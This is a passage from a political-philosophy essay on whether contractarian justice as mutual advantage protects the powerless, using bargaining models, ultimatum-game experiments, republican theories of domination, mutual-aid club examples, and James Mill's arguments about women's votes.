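That leaves 93.75 sacks for Ann and Ben. The product of their gains is largest when the gains are equal, so Ben gets 53.125 sacks and Ann gets 40.625. Ann's satisfaction about Cara brings her total gain to 53.125 as well.

Cara gets 6.25 sacks, but Ann gives up 9.375 to provide them. The other 3.125 go to Ben, who has done nothing for Cara and is better off than if Ann had cared about nobody. This happens because Ann's pleasure at seeing Cara fed makes the agreement worth more to her, and the Nash solution counts that pleasure as part of her gain. Dimock traces such results to the fact that both the Nash solution and Gauthier's rule depend only on how well satisfied each person is, not on what satisfies them. If Ann had kept her feelings to herself, she could have taken 50 sacks, given Cara the same 6.25, and kept 43.75. In terms of grain, counting Ann's sympathy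 in the bargain does no more for Cara than a private gift would, and it leaves Ann with 3.125 fewer sacks.

The same sums can be written in general form. Treat the harvest as one unit, and let Ann's utility, meaning how well satisfied she is overall, be her own share plus *s* times the square root of Cara's share. Then:

- Cara gets *s*²/4.
- Ben gets 1/2 + *s*²/8.
- Ann gets 1/2 − 3*s*²/8.

The example above has *s* = 0.5, so the shares are 0.0625, 0.53125 and 0.40625. Ann gives up three sacks for every two that reach Cara, however strong her sympathy is, as long as she has enough grain to give. If Ann's sympathy doubles, Cara's share quadruples to 25 sacks and Ann's falls to 12.5.

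Hatred quickly reduces what Cara gets. Suppose that Ann feels as she did in the example, but every sack Cara receives annoys Ben as much as losing half a sack himself. Ann now has to make up for his annoyance as well, and the agreement gives Cara only about 2.8 sacks. If Ben's dislike exactly matches Ann's fondness, so that Cara's first sack is as bad for him as losing 5, the two feelings cancel out and Cara gets nothing. In the model, she can't get less than that. In real life, the agreement could include harming her if Ben would give something up to see her suffer and nobody else minded very much.

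### Cara as a hostage

So far Ann has had only her own grain to lose if the talks failed. Suppose now that failure would also hurt Cara, and that Ann would feel this as badly as losing 20 sacks. Ben is still indifferent to Cara. Ann now has more to lose if the talks fail, so she will concede more to reach an agreement. Ben gains 10 sacks, half of Ann's added loss, which raises his share from 53.125 sacks to 63.125 and lowers Ann's from 40.625 to 30.625. Cara still gets 6.25.

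Ann's sympathy for Cara lets Ben use Cara as a hostage. Hampton worried about people who take advantage of someone's love for them, but Ben does not need anyone to love him. He only needs to be able to affect someone Ann loves. If hurting Cara would also hurt Ben, his gain from the threat falls by half of his own loss, so he still benefits as long as carrying it out would hurt Ann more than him. But Ann may doubt that he would carry it out after the talks broke down, when he would have nothing more to gain.

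The figures are the same if Ben threatens no one, but Cara would fall ill from hunger without the harvest and Ben is free to walk away. Gauthier's rule against bettering oneself by making others worse off might stop Ben from threatening to beat Cara, because the threat would make Ann worse off, but it would not stop him from going home, which leaves Ann and Cara no worse off than if he had never been there.

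A safety net for the powerless also strengthens the bargaining position of those who care about them. If a neighbouring village would give Cara 4 sacks whenever the talks failed, Ann would have less to fear from failure, and her share would rise to 45.625 sacks while Ben's fell to 48.125.

Some of these results, including the finding that a carer loses ground to the indifferent, depend heavily on the model's assumption that a fiftieth sack is worth as much to its owner as the first. If each extra sack of their own also mattered less to Ann and Ben, again following a square root, Ben would get 50 sacks, Ann 40 and Cara 10. Cara would do better because Ann would hardly miss the last few sacks, and Ben would gain nothing from Ann's kindness.

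The hostage effect is more robust. Under the Nash solution, anything that makes failing to agree worse for Ann reduces what she gets from the agreement. In this second version of the model, that also hurts Cara, because Ann has less to share with her. The model also has only one carer, and several could share the loss. Finally, it assumes that Ben knows how Ann feels. In practice, Ann would be wise to look indifferent while she and Ben divided the grain, but then she could hardly ask for a rule to protect Cara.

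### Experiments with a person who cannot refuse

Economists have run bargaining experiments that put a real person in roughly Cara's position. The experiments build on the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Responders often turn down small offers, apparently out of indignation. *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games* (Kagel and Wolfe 2000) describes an American version with $10 at stake, in which responders rejected offers of 30 per cent or less at least half the time.

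In *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* (1998), Werner Güth and Eric van Damme added a third player to the ultimatum game, who could only receive. They recruited 216 students in Tilburg, mostly in economics. In each round a proposer divided 120 points, worth 12 Dutch guilders, among all three players, giving everyone at least 5 points. The responder could accept the division or reject it, which left all three with nothing. The students played nine rounds and never met the same partners twice. Sometimes the responder saw the whole proposal, sometimes only his own share, and sometimes only the third player's.

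When responders could see every share, proposers in the later rounds kept about 70 points, offered responders about 40 and gave the third player about 10. Since 5 of those 10 were compulsory, proposers voluntarily gave the third player only roughly 4 per cent of the money. When responders could see only their own share, the third player's share fell close to the minimum. When they could see only the third player's share, responders did worst of all, and on average got even less than the third player. Proposers gave mainly when the responder, who could reject the offer, could see the share.

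The responders didn't stand up for the third player either. Güth and van Damme could not attribute a single rejection to the third player's low share. Many people will give up money to punish an insult to themselves, but these responders did not do so for a stranger who was getting almost nothing. Later experiments had similar results. In *Simultaneous but independent ultimatum game*, Otto and Dittmer (2019) found that across the studies before theirs, players without a veto mostly received comparatively small amounts.

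This result seems at odds with the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has to take whatever he gives. The recipient in that game is just as powerless as the third player in Tilburg, yet more than half of the subjects in a 1994 experiment, which Kagel and Wolfe also cite, gave something away when they had $5 or $10 to divide. The comparison is rough, because the 1994 result is a count of the givers and the Tilburg result is an average amount. Still, the difference makes sense, because a dictator has only his own wishes to weigh against the recipient's, while the proposer in Tilburg also had to win the responder's consent, and could do so at the least expense to himself by giving less to the player who could not object.

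*Facing expectations* (Heintz, Celse and colleagues, 2015) argues that people in dictator games give because they don't want to disappoint their partner, not because they prefer a more generous division for its own sake. If so, some of what looks like sympathy in these games is a response to the partner's expectations. That motive would do less to protect someone who had learned to expect nothing, and it would not protect a being that has no expectations.

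Kagel and Wolfe changed the rules and showed that even the possibility of having power can protect someone. Each proposer divided $15 between herself and two others, and a random draw then decided which of those two could accept or reject the offer. Because either of them might get this veto, proposers nearly always offered both the same amount. This is again the logic of insurance, and it does not help someone who everyone knows will never have a veto.

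The same experiment tested how much responders cared about the player who had lost the draw. If the responder rejected the offer, he and the proposer got nothing, but the other player received a consolation prize of $0, $1, $3 or $12, depending on the session. A responder who cared about her should have been more willing to reject a poor offer when she would get $12. But responders rejected 21 per cent of offers when the prize was $0 and 20 per cent when it was $12. They seem to have looked only at their own share, rejecting 80 per cent of offers below $2.50 and 12 per cent of the rest.

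In *Fairness in bargaining*, Bereby-Meyer and Niederle (2005) had ninety people play games over $10 in which rejecting an offer sent $0, $5 or $10 to the player who had no share in the proposed division. That player was a bystander in one type of game and the proposer in the other. Responders were more willing to reject a low offer when the money would go to the bystander. This could be sympathy for the bystander, but it could just as well be reluctance to reward a proposer who had made a mean offer. The results for different amounts favour the second explanation, since sympathy should have had the greatest effect when the bystander stood to gain the most. Rejections were more common when the bystander would get $5 than when she would get nothing, but they were no more common at $10 than at zero.

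Perhaps the bystanders did badly because they seemed remote from the people making the decisions. Goerg, Güth and colleagues (2008), in *Distributive fairness in an intercultural ultimatum game*, tested the influence of distance by having people play a three-person game either with others from the same place or with people from other regions or countries. Proposers' selfishness depended on where they came from, but neither proposers nor responders treated the other players very differently according to where those players lived. They also cite a version of the game that Güth, Schmidt and Sutter ran through a newspaper, in *Bargaining Outside the Lab* (2007), where people who took part over the internet acted more selfishly than those who replied by post or fax.

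We can learn little about love from these experiments, because the players were strangers bargaining over small sums and the third player was usually another student who was no poorer than the rest. Ann might have fought much harder for Cara, whom she knows and who may starve. But many of the beings who depend on indirect protection are strangers to everyone who bargains, and for them the results are discouraging. People who will give a little to a powerless stranger when nobody else has a claim on the money gave very little when someone with a veto also wanted it.

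Kagel and Wolfe also came close to testing the hostage effect. In some games the third player lost money if the responder rejected the offer, so a responder who cared about her had a reason to accept less for himself. This did not change how often responders rejected offers. They did not care enough about her for proposers to have used her as a hostage.

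## Protection that depends on goodwill

Suppose Ann does win Cara a place in the shed. Ann may later lose interest in her, move away, or die, and Cara can do nothing about it. Eriksson (2024), in an article in Swedish, describes critics who think it deeply unjust that people should depend on the shifting goodwill of others merely because they are seriously ill or disabled.

How contractarians should answer depends on which objection they face. In *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, Van Schoelandt distinguishes three: that a system of mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, that it does not guarantee their protection, and that it is unlikely to protect them.

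One example would refute the claim that protection is impossible. Ann's deal with Ben over the shed is such an example, provided sympathy counts in the bargain. Vanderschraaf's model of players who share with helpless partners is meant to be another, and his players need no sympathy.

Van Schoelandt concedes that contractarians cannot guarantee protection, and says they must therefore argue that a guarantee is too much to demand of a conception of justice. He has a point, because no conception of justice can make people behave justly. Villagers who agreed with Brian Barry that they owed everyone impartial concern could still be greedy enough to let Cara starve.

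However, a critic may mean something else by a guarantee. On Barry's view, villagers who let Cara starve wrong her, whatever they have agreed among themselves. On a theory of mutual advantage, whether they wrong her depends on the agreement, and if nobody with bargaining power wanted her fed, they have done her no injustice. It seems reasonable to expect a conception of justice to settle this question in Cara's favour. Van Schoelandt leaves the question aside because his paper is about whether the vulnerable receive the benefits of justice, not whether anyone owes them those benefits. Gauthier would have been unmoved, since he told readers to trust the theory if his conclusions offended their moral intuitions.

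Whether protection is likely is an empirical question. Van Schoelandt treats it as a subject for research, both into what leads people to include the vulnerable and into what makes people vulnerable. The answer will differ between societies, but in every society some people have nobody's goodwill, and those who do have it can lose it.

### Weak and unloved

One critic of Gauthier imagines two men, Big and Little. Each can produce one happy day for himself or two for the other, so if they cooperate they have two happy days each instead of one. But Big can also produce three happy days for himself by burning Little alive. If Big cares only about himself, he prefers three days to two, and Gauthier's theory gives him no reason to spare Little. The less Little can offer, the smaller the gain for which Big would burn him. If cooperating would bring Big only 1.1 happy days, he would burn Little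 for 1.2.

Gauthier has few ways to block this result. Big would agree to a rule against burning people if he did not know which of the two men he would be, but Gauthier's bargainers know who they are. Gauthier's ban on bettering oneself by making others worse off doesn't protect Little either, on this critic's reading, because it applies only between people who intend to cooperate, and Big gains more by using Little than by cooperating with him. Because Gauthier derives all of morality from people's own aims, he also cannot follow theorists such as T. M. Scanlon, who can say that their contract covers only one part of morality and that the reasons against cruelty come from another part.

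A third person who cared about Little could save him by making Big a better offer. She would have to give Big more than one happy day, because he gets three from the fire and two from cooperation. The less Little could produce for Big, the more she would have to offer. If Little could produce only 1.1 days for Big, she would have to offer more than 1.9. If Little could produce nothing, she would have to offer more than two, because Big's alternative to the fire would then be the single day he can make by himself.

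The critic objects that such a morality permits people to do anything to those who are weak enough and whom nobody powerful loves. Appealing to the bargainers' sympathies does not answer this objection, because it offers nothing to people who have no sympathiser. Eriksson observes that most parents love their disabled children, but once the parents are gone, there may be nobody left who both loves the children and has something to contribute. Some will have devoted partners or friends, but others will not.

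Eriksson also considers the suggestion that helpless people could earn their share by giving love and care to those who provide for them. She thinks this would poison the relationship. Cara's life would depend on making Ann feel loved, while Ann could treat Cara as badly as she pleased without losing any of her grain. The arrangement would also be hard on people who were not especially affectionate, or who lived among people who were impossible to love.

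### The kindly master

Republicans (philosophers who take their idea of freedom from ancient Rome) think that Cara would have something to complain about even if Ann's affection never wavered. Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that the Romans used *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will. A slave whose master let him do as he liked was still a slave. The law protected a free person's ability to make a standard range of choices, whatever anyone else wanted.

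Domination, in this sense, is being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will, even if they never use it. Pettit defines interfering with a choice as removing one of the options, penalizing it, deceiving the chooser about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. His modern example is a worker who can say what she likes at election time only because her employer, who could fire her for her political opinions, allows it.

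The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the generally well-meaning slave master as a standard example in this tradition. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, add nineteenth-century husbands in Britain and America. Some masters and husbands were cruel, some were kind, and some felt uneasy about their power, but law and custom left all of them considerable freedom to use or threaten violence. The wife of a kind man was better off than the wife of a cruel one, but she too could do as she liked only as long as he remained well disposed.

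Pettit is mainly concerned with powers of this kind over the basic liberties, which are the choices people need for a good life in their society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and what to say. He thinks people have enough protection, even if it is imperfect, when they can look one another in the eye and the other's power to interfere gives them no good reason for fear or deference.

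Cara would fail this test. Ann decides whether she eats, so Cara has good reason to laugh at Ann's jokes even if Ann has never threatened her. Letting Cara go hungry may not count as interference on Pettit's definition, because it takes away nothing that Cara could have had without Ann. But if Ann could stop feeding Cara for talking to Ben, Ann has the same sort of power as the employer. The idea of domination fits less well for people with few or no choices to interfere with. Newborn babies and people not yet born depend on goodwill at least as much as Cara does, but they can't flatter anyone and have no opinions to suppress.

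### A power that nobody will use

Several philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that the probability of interference is what matters. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) summarises this criticism as the claim that everything valuable in republican freedom, including the assurance it gives, comes from how likely people are to leave us alone over time. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower everyone in the neighbourhood but lives by himself, foraging and meditating. In Kramer's view, the giant dominates his neighbours without making them any less free.

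Pettit answers that you have two reasons to worry about someone who has power over you. One is the chance that he will use it, which may be small. The other is that he has it at all, however unlikely he is to use it. Lovett and Pettit deny that republicans neglect probability. Since no protection is perfect, republicans want to make it as likely as possible that anyone who tried to interfere would fail. A master's kindness only makes him less likely to try.

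Much of the complaint against the kindly master can still be about probabilities. Suppose that Ann has a 1 per cent chance of putting Cara out this year if Cara is grateful and agreeable, and a 30 per cent chance if Cara argues with her. Cara will be agreeable, so she will very probably keep her home. But she can't argue without putting her home at much greater risk, and that is a loss even if she never wanted to argue. A law that made her equally safe whatever she said would be better for her, and we can explain why without appealing to a power that Ann would never use in any circumstances.

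That leaves the case of a master who would not interfere whatever his slave did. Simpson is sympathetic to Kramer and Niko Kolodny's view that the wrong here is the slave's inferior status. Pettit thinks their view misses something, because on Kolodny's account a master could presumably end the subordination by refusing to exercise or endorse his power, even though he would still have it. Neither side thinks the slave's safety settles the matter. If they are right, Cara has a complaint even if her carer will never fail her, although it is much less urgent than hunger.

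### Everyone depends on somebody

Simpson argues that nobody could ever have the freedom Pettit describes. He imagines a slave who can fight off any one of his three masters but not two of them together. If one master wants to attack him and the other two are kind, either of those two could endanger him by changing her mind. If all three are kind, two would have to change their minds before he was in danger, but he is still safe only because they are well disposed towards him, and he would be wise to stay in their favor.

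Simpson also describes a real counterpart, a young Dalit, a member of the group once called untouchable, at a village well in India that the upper castes also use. Within living memory, people lynched Dalits for taking water from such wells. This man is strong and carries a knife, so no single villager could hurt him, though a group could. If the villagers have all come to believe in the dignity of every person, he can draw water without a thought of danger, even though nothing but their beliefs has changed.

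The law might protect a person from his neighbours, but he then needs protection from the state that enforces it. In Pettit's theory, citizens provide this by standing ready to resist a government that stops answering to them. Simpson argues that citizens who can jointly control a state can also jointly do what they like to any one person. If that power is enough for domination, everyone is dominated, including kings and generals. Simpson concludes that freedom always depends partly on civic virtue, by which he means people's inner resistance to the temptation to invade others' lives.

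Pettit replies that Simpson has confused the possibility that an existing agent will interfere with you and the possibility that an agent able to do so will come into existence. People who could gang up on you, but don't know that they could, do not yet form an agent. Pettit contrasts them with the customers of a café who are all hostile racists. These customers dominate a stranger who walks in if each of them knows that the others would back him in ordering the stranger out. The reformed villagers differ from the customers because anyone who started an attack at the well could expect no help.

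Pettit is probably right that the man at the well is better placed than the stranger in the café. But their positions differ only in what the people around them want and know about one another, so Simpson is right that protection depends on somebody's continued will. This is true of bargainers too, since Ben keeps his barn because enough people are willing to respect his rights or enforce them. Contractarians can therefore say that Cara is not the only one who depends on what other people want. Her position is still much worse than Ben's, because fewer people would have to turn against her, they could do it faster, and they would lose less by it.

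### What it takes to withdraw protection

A slave who relies on one kindly master is in danger as soon as that master changes his mind, whereas someone who relies on a well-established law is usually safe until many legislators, judges, police officers and voters change theirs. But adding more protectors helps only if each could do the job alone. Suppose Cara depends on carers who each have a 5 per cent chance of losing interest within ten years, independently of the others. With one carer, her chance of losing protection is one in 20. With three, any of whom could protect her alone, it is one in 8,000. But if protecting her takes all three, it is about one in seven. The assumption of independence is also generous, because people often lose interest in a cause at the same time, when it goes out of fashion or money gets short.

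Speed matters because it determines whether anyone can help in time. A slave owner can change his mind in minutes. Opponents of a law normally have to announce what they want, argue for it and win a vote before they can repeal it. That gives the people it protects, or their friends, time to look for allies, and it would give Cara time to find another shed.

The largest difference is that Ann would lose food by breaking with Ben but gain it if they stopped feeding Cara. If Ann breaks with Ben while they are feeding Cara, her share of the harvest falls from 14 sacks to 10. If the two of them stop feeding Cara, they gain 2 sacks each. Ann could therefore come to dislike Ben a good deal and still not think it worthwhile to break with him. Cara will be fed only as long as somebody wants her fed strongly enough to make up for what she eats.

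A carer who abandoned Cara while still caring about her would suffer at the thought of Cara going hungry. But this deterrent is strong only while she has no wish to abandon Cara, and it disappears once she stops caring. Ben's protection does not depend on Ann's feelings about him, because she needs his help at harvest either way.

Carers who foresaw that they might stop caring could make it harder for themselves to withdraw their protection later. Ann might put grain in a store that she cannot reopen, or make a promise to someone who would hold her to it. A better method, if it works, is to tie Cara's protection to something that the bargainers need for themselves, so that nobody can stop protecting her without weakening his own position. A general rule could do this, and it would bind people who had never cared about Cara as well as those who had stopped.

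### The Provider-Recipient Game

Vanderschraaf's Provider-Recipient Game, a model of sharing with active and inactive partners, contains a rule of this sort. As Eriksson describes it, the players change partners every round, and the game has no fixed end. A provider is in effect playing the ultimatum game with an active partner and the dictator game with an inactive one.

The players track who is innocent and who is guilty. Everyone starts out innocent, and a player becomes guilty by offering an innocent partner less than half. Providers give half to an innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one. Active recipients accept an innocent provider's offer but destroy the good if the provider is guilty, even when his offer is generous.

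A provider whose innocent partner is inactive could keep everything, and she could not stop him. But he would then be guilty, so in later rounds providers would give him nothing, and active partners would destroy whatever he produced. If the game is likely to go on long enough, he does better by handing over half. A player who is inactive in every round never gets the chance to offer anyone too little, so she stays innocent for the whole game and receives half of the good from providers who may not care about her.

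To include her, Vanderschraaf gives up what he calls the Contribution Requirement, the principle that only those who contribute to the cooperative surplus are owed a share of it. He instead requires contributions only from those who can make them. In his 2011 article, he even concluded that the real problem for justice as mutual advantage is that it might include too much. Without the requirement, he argued, a society might have to extend the benefits of justice to human embryos and some animals.

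### A club of ten

Sugden had earlier studied a similar rule in the Mutual Aid Game. He based it on a custom from before the welfare state, when workers in some British working-class communities took up collections for members too sick or injured to work. In his model, a worker who fails to contribute loses his good standing, and the others stop helping him until he contributes again. This is milder than Vanderschraaf's rule, under which one mean offer makes a player guilty permanently. Sugden regards the Provider-Recipient Game as essentially the Mutual Aid Game with some added members who can never contribute but whom the others always count as in good standing.

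A club of ten members illustrates the rule. In each period, one member, chosen at random, falls sick, and every other member who can contribute gives up 1 to provide a benefit worth 3 to the sick member. If all ten can contribute, the sick member receives nine contributions worth 27 in total. Each member has a one in ten chance of receiving 27 and a nine in ten chance of giving up 1, so the average net gain per member is 2.7 − 0.9 = 1.8 a period.

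Suppose that one member, Dora, can never pay. Each able member then receives only eight contributions when sick, worth 24, which averages 2.4 a period. If the club includes Dora, each able member still pays an average of 0.9, for a net gain of 1.5. If it excludes her, they no longer pay when she is sick, so their average payment drops to 0.8 and their net gain rises to 1.6. Without a club they would gain nothing. Dora receives an average of 2.7 a period in the club and nothing outside it.

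Suppose the club includes Dora, and she falls sick. An able member who doesn't care about her might prefer to keep his 1. But he would lose his good standing, and if he fell sick in the next period he would miss contributions worth 24. His chance of falling sick is one in ten, so he would be risking about 2.4 to save 1. As long as the club is more than 40 per cent likely to last another period, he does better to pay, so no able member can gain by being the only one who refuses to pay for Dora.

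However, the nine can together gain 0.1 each per period by changing the rule so that members no longer have to pay for Dora. They could not do this if they didn't know which member would never be able to pay, but once they know it is Dora, self-interest no longer gives them a reason to keep her.

The nine might still leave the rule alone because reopening it is risky. If they fell out over the change and the club collapsed, they would lose everything it gave them. With only 0.1 to gain, they would be foolish to try if the risk of collapse were more than about 6 per cent. This gives Dora some security, but it weakens quickly as more members become unable to pay.

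| Members who can never pay | Gain to each able member if the club includes them | Gain if it excludes them | Risk of collapse that would deter the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 63% |
| 6 | 0 | 0.6 | No risk would deter it |

With six such members, the other four lose nothing by breaking up an inclusive club. A club could reach this point without admitting anyone new, for instance if AI made most members' work worthless.

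### Why would the able include her?

Sugden does not think that including Dora is mutually advantageous. He suggests imagining that such customs begin with two self-interested people, like Hume's farmers, who come to help each other and are then joined by others. Such a pair would never include someone who couldn't help, so Dora is included later, for a reason other than mutual advantage.

He describes two ways this could happen. The first draws on Hume's remark that people tend to apply a general rule beyond the cases that gave rise to it. They could easily move from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". The second is that the able members act out of humanity. They have set up an insurance scheme that is vital to each of them, and it would be inhumane to shut out someone who, through no fault of her own, cannot contribute.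 Once they have let her in, each of them has a self-interested reason to keep the rule, because each would lose by breaking it alone.

Over time, the members come to regard paying for Dora as a moral obligation. Sugden's explanation is that people resent someone who deliberately harms them by doing what they had good reason to think he would not do, and that bystanders who follow the rule themselves sympathize with them. He argues that in Hume's theory, duties of humanity differ from duties of justice only in what causes the feelings behind them. If the members owe Dora their help, feel that they owe it, and have an interest in giving it, Sugden does not see what anyone would add by calling it justice.

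This largely answers the complaint about goodwill. The members needed some sympathy, or just a habit of generalising, when they made the rule, but they don't all need it afterwards. A member who cares nothing for Dora still contributes, because he wants the others to help him. But Dora has reason to ask for more than Sugden offers, because the able members could all gain by changing the rule and she doesn't know what will stop them.

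Eriksson raises a similar question about Vanderschraaf's argument. She notes that, with suitable punishments, self-interested players can sustain almost any behaviour, including leaving out those who will never provide. Vanderschraaf shows that players who already follow the inclusive rule have reason to keep following it, but not why self-interested people would choose it over the narrower rule or agree to punish those who broke it.

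She also argues that he brings in a moral assumption by asking people to contribute only if they can. The assumption seems to be that everyone should have a share unless they refuse to do their part. Many people would find this attractive, but it does not follow from mutual advantage, and Vanderschraaf had himself objected to Gauthier's building morality into the starting point in much the same way. Another critic makes the vulnerability objection more demanding by pointing out that those who press it believe justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in all relevant situations, while Vanderschraaf has shown only that mutual advantage can produce concern for the vulnerable in some. No model of what self-interested people might do could satisfy that demand. Eriksson's objection is more worrying for someone in Dora's position because it concerns whether the help will continue.

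Eriksson reviews several attempts by philosophers to show that people like Dora contribute after all. One argument is that whether an impairment disables someone depends on how a society arranges its work and buildings, so many more people could contribute if they had ramps, retraining or better equipment. She agrees, but points out that self-interested people would pay for these things only if they got more back. In the club, the nine able members would each gain 1.8 instead of 1.6 if a treatment enabled Dora to contribute, so they would each spend up to 0.2 per period on it and leave her untreated if it cost more. If they were already committed to keeping her in the club, the limit would be 0.3, because their gain would rise from 1.5 to 1.8.

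Another suggestion is that severely disabled people contribute by trusting others and so raising the level of trust in society, but people without disabilities can do that too. A third is that they contribute by obeying the law, but as Vanderschraaf himself points out, a person's obedience is worth little to others if she could do them little harm by breaking the law. And if others promised only to leave such a person in peace, she would still have no food.

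Eriksson finds the theory more promising as an explanation of why people share. She suggests that during human evolution, sharing with anyone in need may have benefited everyone, because working out who was permanently helpless and who would recover was more trouble than it was worth. This could explain why so many people feel that they should help someone like Dora. But it gives them no self-interested reason to keep helping her once a doctor can easily tell them that she will never be able to pay.

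So the able members need some other reason to keep the rule, and even very weak sympathy can supply it. Each of them loses 0.1 a period by keeping Dora in the club, and she gains 2.7, so any member who gives her good at least 4 per cent of the weight he gives his own will want her to stay. Ann could protect Cara only by bearing most of the loss herself, but in the club nine people share it, and the rule prevents any of them from leaving it to the rest.

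When fewer people share the cost, each has to care more about those who can't pay. If five of the ten could never pay, the other five would have to give those people's good about 7 per cent of the weight they gave their own. If nine could never pay, their protection would depend entirely on the tenth, who would get nothing back when he fell sick. He would have to give the others' good a third of the weight he gave his own, and he could end the arrangement whenever he liked.

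## Disempowered humans: women, children and the distant poor

In early nineteenth-century Britain, people used indirect protection as a reason to refuse others the vote. Edmund Burke and later Whig politicians argued that a Parliament elected by a few could look after everyone's interests, an idea known as virtual representation. The philosopher James Mill, Jeremy Bentham's chief ally, thought this idea was a cover for the selfish interests of the few. But Terence Ball points out in Liberty Matters' *Professor Peart's Mill* (2014) that Mill relied on the same idea when he discussed women.

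James Mill's essay "Government" (1820) starts from a view of human nature as bleak as Hobbes's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill*, he assumed that people want happiness for as little work as possible, and will live off other people's labour unless somebody stops them. He concluded that a king will exploit his subjects, and an aristocracy will exploit the common people. His remedy was to use frequent elections and short terms to give rulers the same interests as the ruled. This would work only if the voters had the same interests as the whole community.

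He then asked who could be left out of the electorate without harm. His answer, reprinted in Liberty Fund's *James Mill on Women and Representative Government*, was that people whose interests are "indisputably included" in those of others could be "struck off without inconvenience". He meant children and women. He thought children's interests were included in their parents', and almost all women's in those of their fathers or husbands.

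John Stuart Mill called this the worst paragraph his father ever wrote. James Mill protested that he had never said women *should* be excluded. According to his son's *Autobiography*, quoted in Liberty Matters' *How James Might Have Been Improved*, he was only asking how far the vote could be restricted without endangering good government, and he had said much the same about men under forty.

The strongest version of his argument doesn't require husbands to be kind. A labourer and his wife eat at the same table, so if a Parliament of landlords makes bread expensive, they both go hungry. A husband who votes against the landlords therefore protects his wife whether or not he loves her. This shared interest would protect her more safely than his sympathy, because it would outlast his affection. The argument also implies that giving women the vote would not change what governments did, which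 later generations could check.

But a husband's vote protects his wife only from people outside the household. It does nothing to protect her from him.

### Why a guardian may fail

William Thompson, an Irish socialist, answered James Mill's paragraph with a book, *Appeal of One Half the Human Race* (1825). He described himself as the scribe of ideas he shared with his friend Anna Wheeler. He began with the women not covered by James Mill's "almost all". Widows and fatherless single women had no man whose interests could include theirs, but James Mill's essay excluded them anyway. Thompson also argued that adult daughters usually had more in common with their mothers than with their fathers. The law recognised that parents and grown children could want different things, since it ended a father's control when his children came of age.

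Marriage then put a woman back in the legal position of a child. Her husband could keep her at home and away from her friends. Some men claimed that his desire for her made up for this, much as Hume had thought that women's charms won them a share in the rights of society. Thompson replied that law and custom both made a wife depend on her husband for sexual pleasure, but did not make him depend on her.

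He also took the husband's legal powers as evidence against James Mill, since men would hardly insist on a right to command people who already wanted the same things. And even if husbands and wives had identical interests, that would be no reason to give the vote to husbands rather than wives, since wives could equally well vote for both.

Thompson accepted that a daughter's interests were tied to her father's in one sense. When the master of a house prospers, everyone in it can expect better treatment, including the servants and the animals. But the daughter could expect this even if she had no higher standing in the house than a cat.

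James Mill could not easily rely on men's kindness to protect women, because he had argued that men needed the vote on the grounds that anyone with power over others will abuse it. If men use their power over women well, that rule has an exception covering half the human race, or about three quarters once children are included, and a king could claim to be an exception too.

The historian Thomas Macaulay, then a young Whig and an opponent of James Mill's reforms, made use of this difficulty in 1829. He agreed that a respectable Englishman's interests might well coincide with his wife's, because the man enjoyed being loved, liked to see her pleased, and did not want the neighbours to think him mean. So most of what James Mill had called shared interest was sympathy, supported by some fear of disgrace. Macaulay also saw how much this sympathy varied. Over most of the world, he wrote, women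 were servants or slaves, and even where men treated them best, the laws were against them on nearly every point that mattered to them.

Macaulay wanted to show that if men's kind feelings were enough to protect women, an aristocracy's kind feelings might at least keep it from oppressing the poor as badly as it could. He was not campaigning for women's votes, but a reader who would not trust the aristocracy has the same reason not to trust husbands.

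John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), assumed much better guardians than Thompson had. He thought that the classes who then governed Britain sincerely wanted to help working people, made considerable sacrifices for them, and were if anything too lavish with their charity. Yet he doubted that members of Parliament ever considered a question from a working man's point of view. He thought almost all the leading members of both Houses were sure that employers were right about strikes, although anyone who had studied the subject knew that the strikers had a serious case. He wrote that even when nobody wishes them harm, "the interest of the excluded is always in danger of being overlooked".

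This complaint differs from Thompson's. A husband who gains by controlling his wife's property has a reason to ignore what she wants, even if he knows what it is. The members of Parliament John Stuart Mill described had goodwill but lacked information, so they could have done better by listening. In the bargain between Ann and Ben, a carer like them would give something up to provide what she imagined Cara needed, and Cara could not correct her.

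Even an unselfish, well-informed guardian may change or be succeeded by someone worse, so the ward needs a way to hold the guardian accountable. John Stuart Mill thought that even if women rightly belonged under the authority of men, which he denied, they would need the vote to protect them from abuses of it. He expected male voters' interests to differ from women's on such questions as whether a wife could own property or how severely to punish men who beat their wives. While women had no vote, he wanted voting to be public, partly so that a man's wife and daughters could find out how he had voted on such laws. They could then reproach him, but they still could not vote out the member of Parliament he had supported.

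He also noticed that a vote would help a wife at home. It would give her bargaining power in her marriage, because she would have something that her husband wanted and could not take from her, and he would have to discuss politics with her to get it. He added that no harm would be done if women merely voted as their husbands told them.

Children cannot be protected in the same way. Thompson called it a fiction that children share their parents' interests, since if they did, nobody would need laws against parents who abuse them. But he accepted that children should not vote, because they could not use a vote for their own benefit or anyone else's. He insisted that this reason stops applying when a child grows up and never applied to women. Someone who cannot act for herself needs a guardian, but that doesn't make the guardian's interests the same as hers.

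### Children's lives after women's suffrage

American states gave women the vote at different times over half a century, until a constitutional amendment extended it to the whole country in 1920. Grant Miller's *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008) uses these differences in timing to compare changes in each state after women gained the vote with changes elsewhere. Legislators began to vote differently almost at once, and local spending on public health jumped by roughly 35 per cent. The money paid for large campaigns in which health workers taught hygiene door to door. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year across the country.

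If men's votes had already represented women's interests, politicians would have had no reason to change anything. James Mill's claim therefore fails even on the survival of the voters' own children.

States did not adopt women's suffrage at random, so the comparison is not an experiment. A state where men were becoming more concerned about children might have both given women the vote and spent more on health. But the changes were sudden, and attitudes usually shift gradually, which counts against this explanation. So does the fact that the only deaths to decline were from childhood infections that better hygiene could prevent. Growing prosperity would probably have reduced other deaths too.

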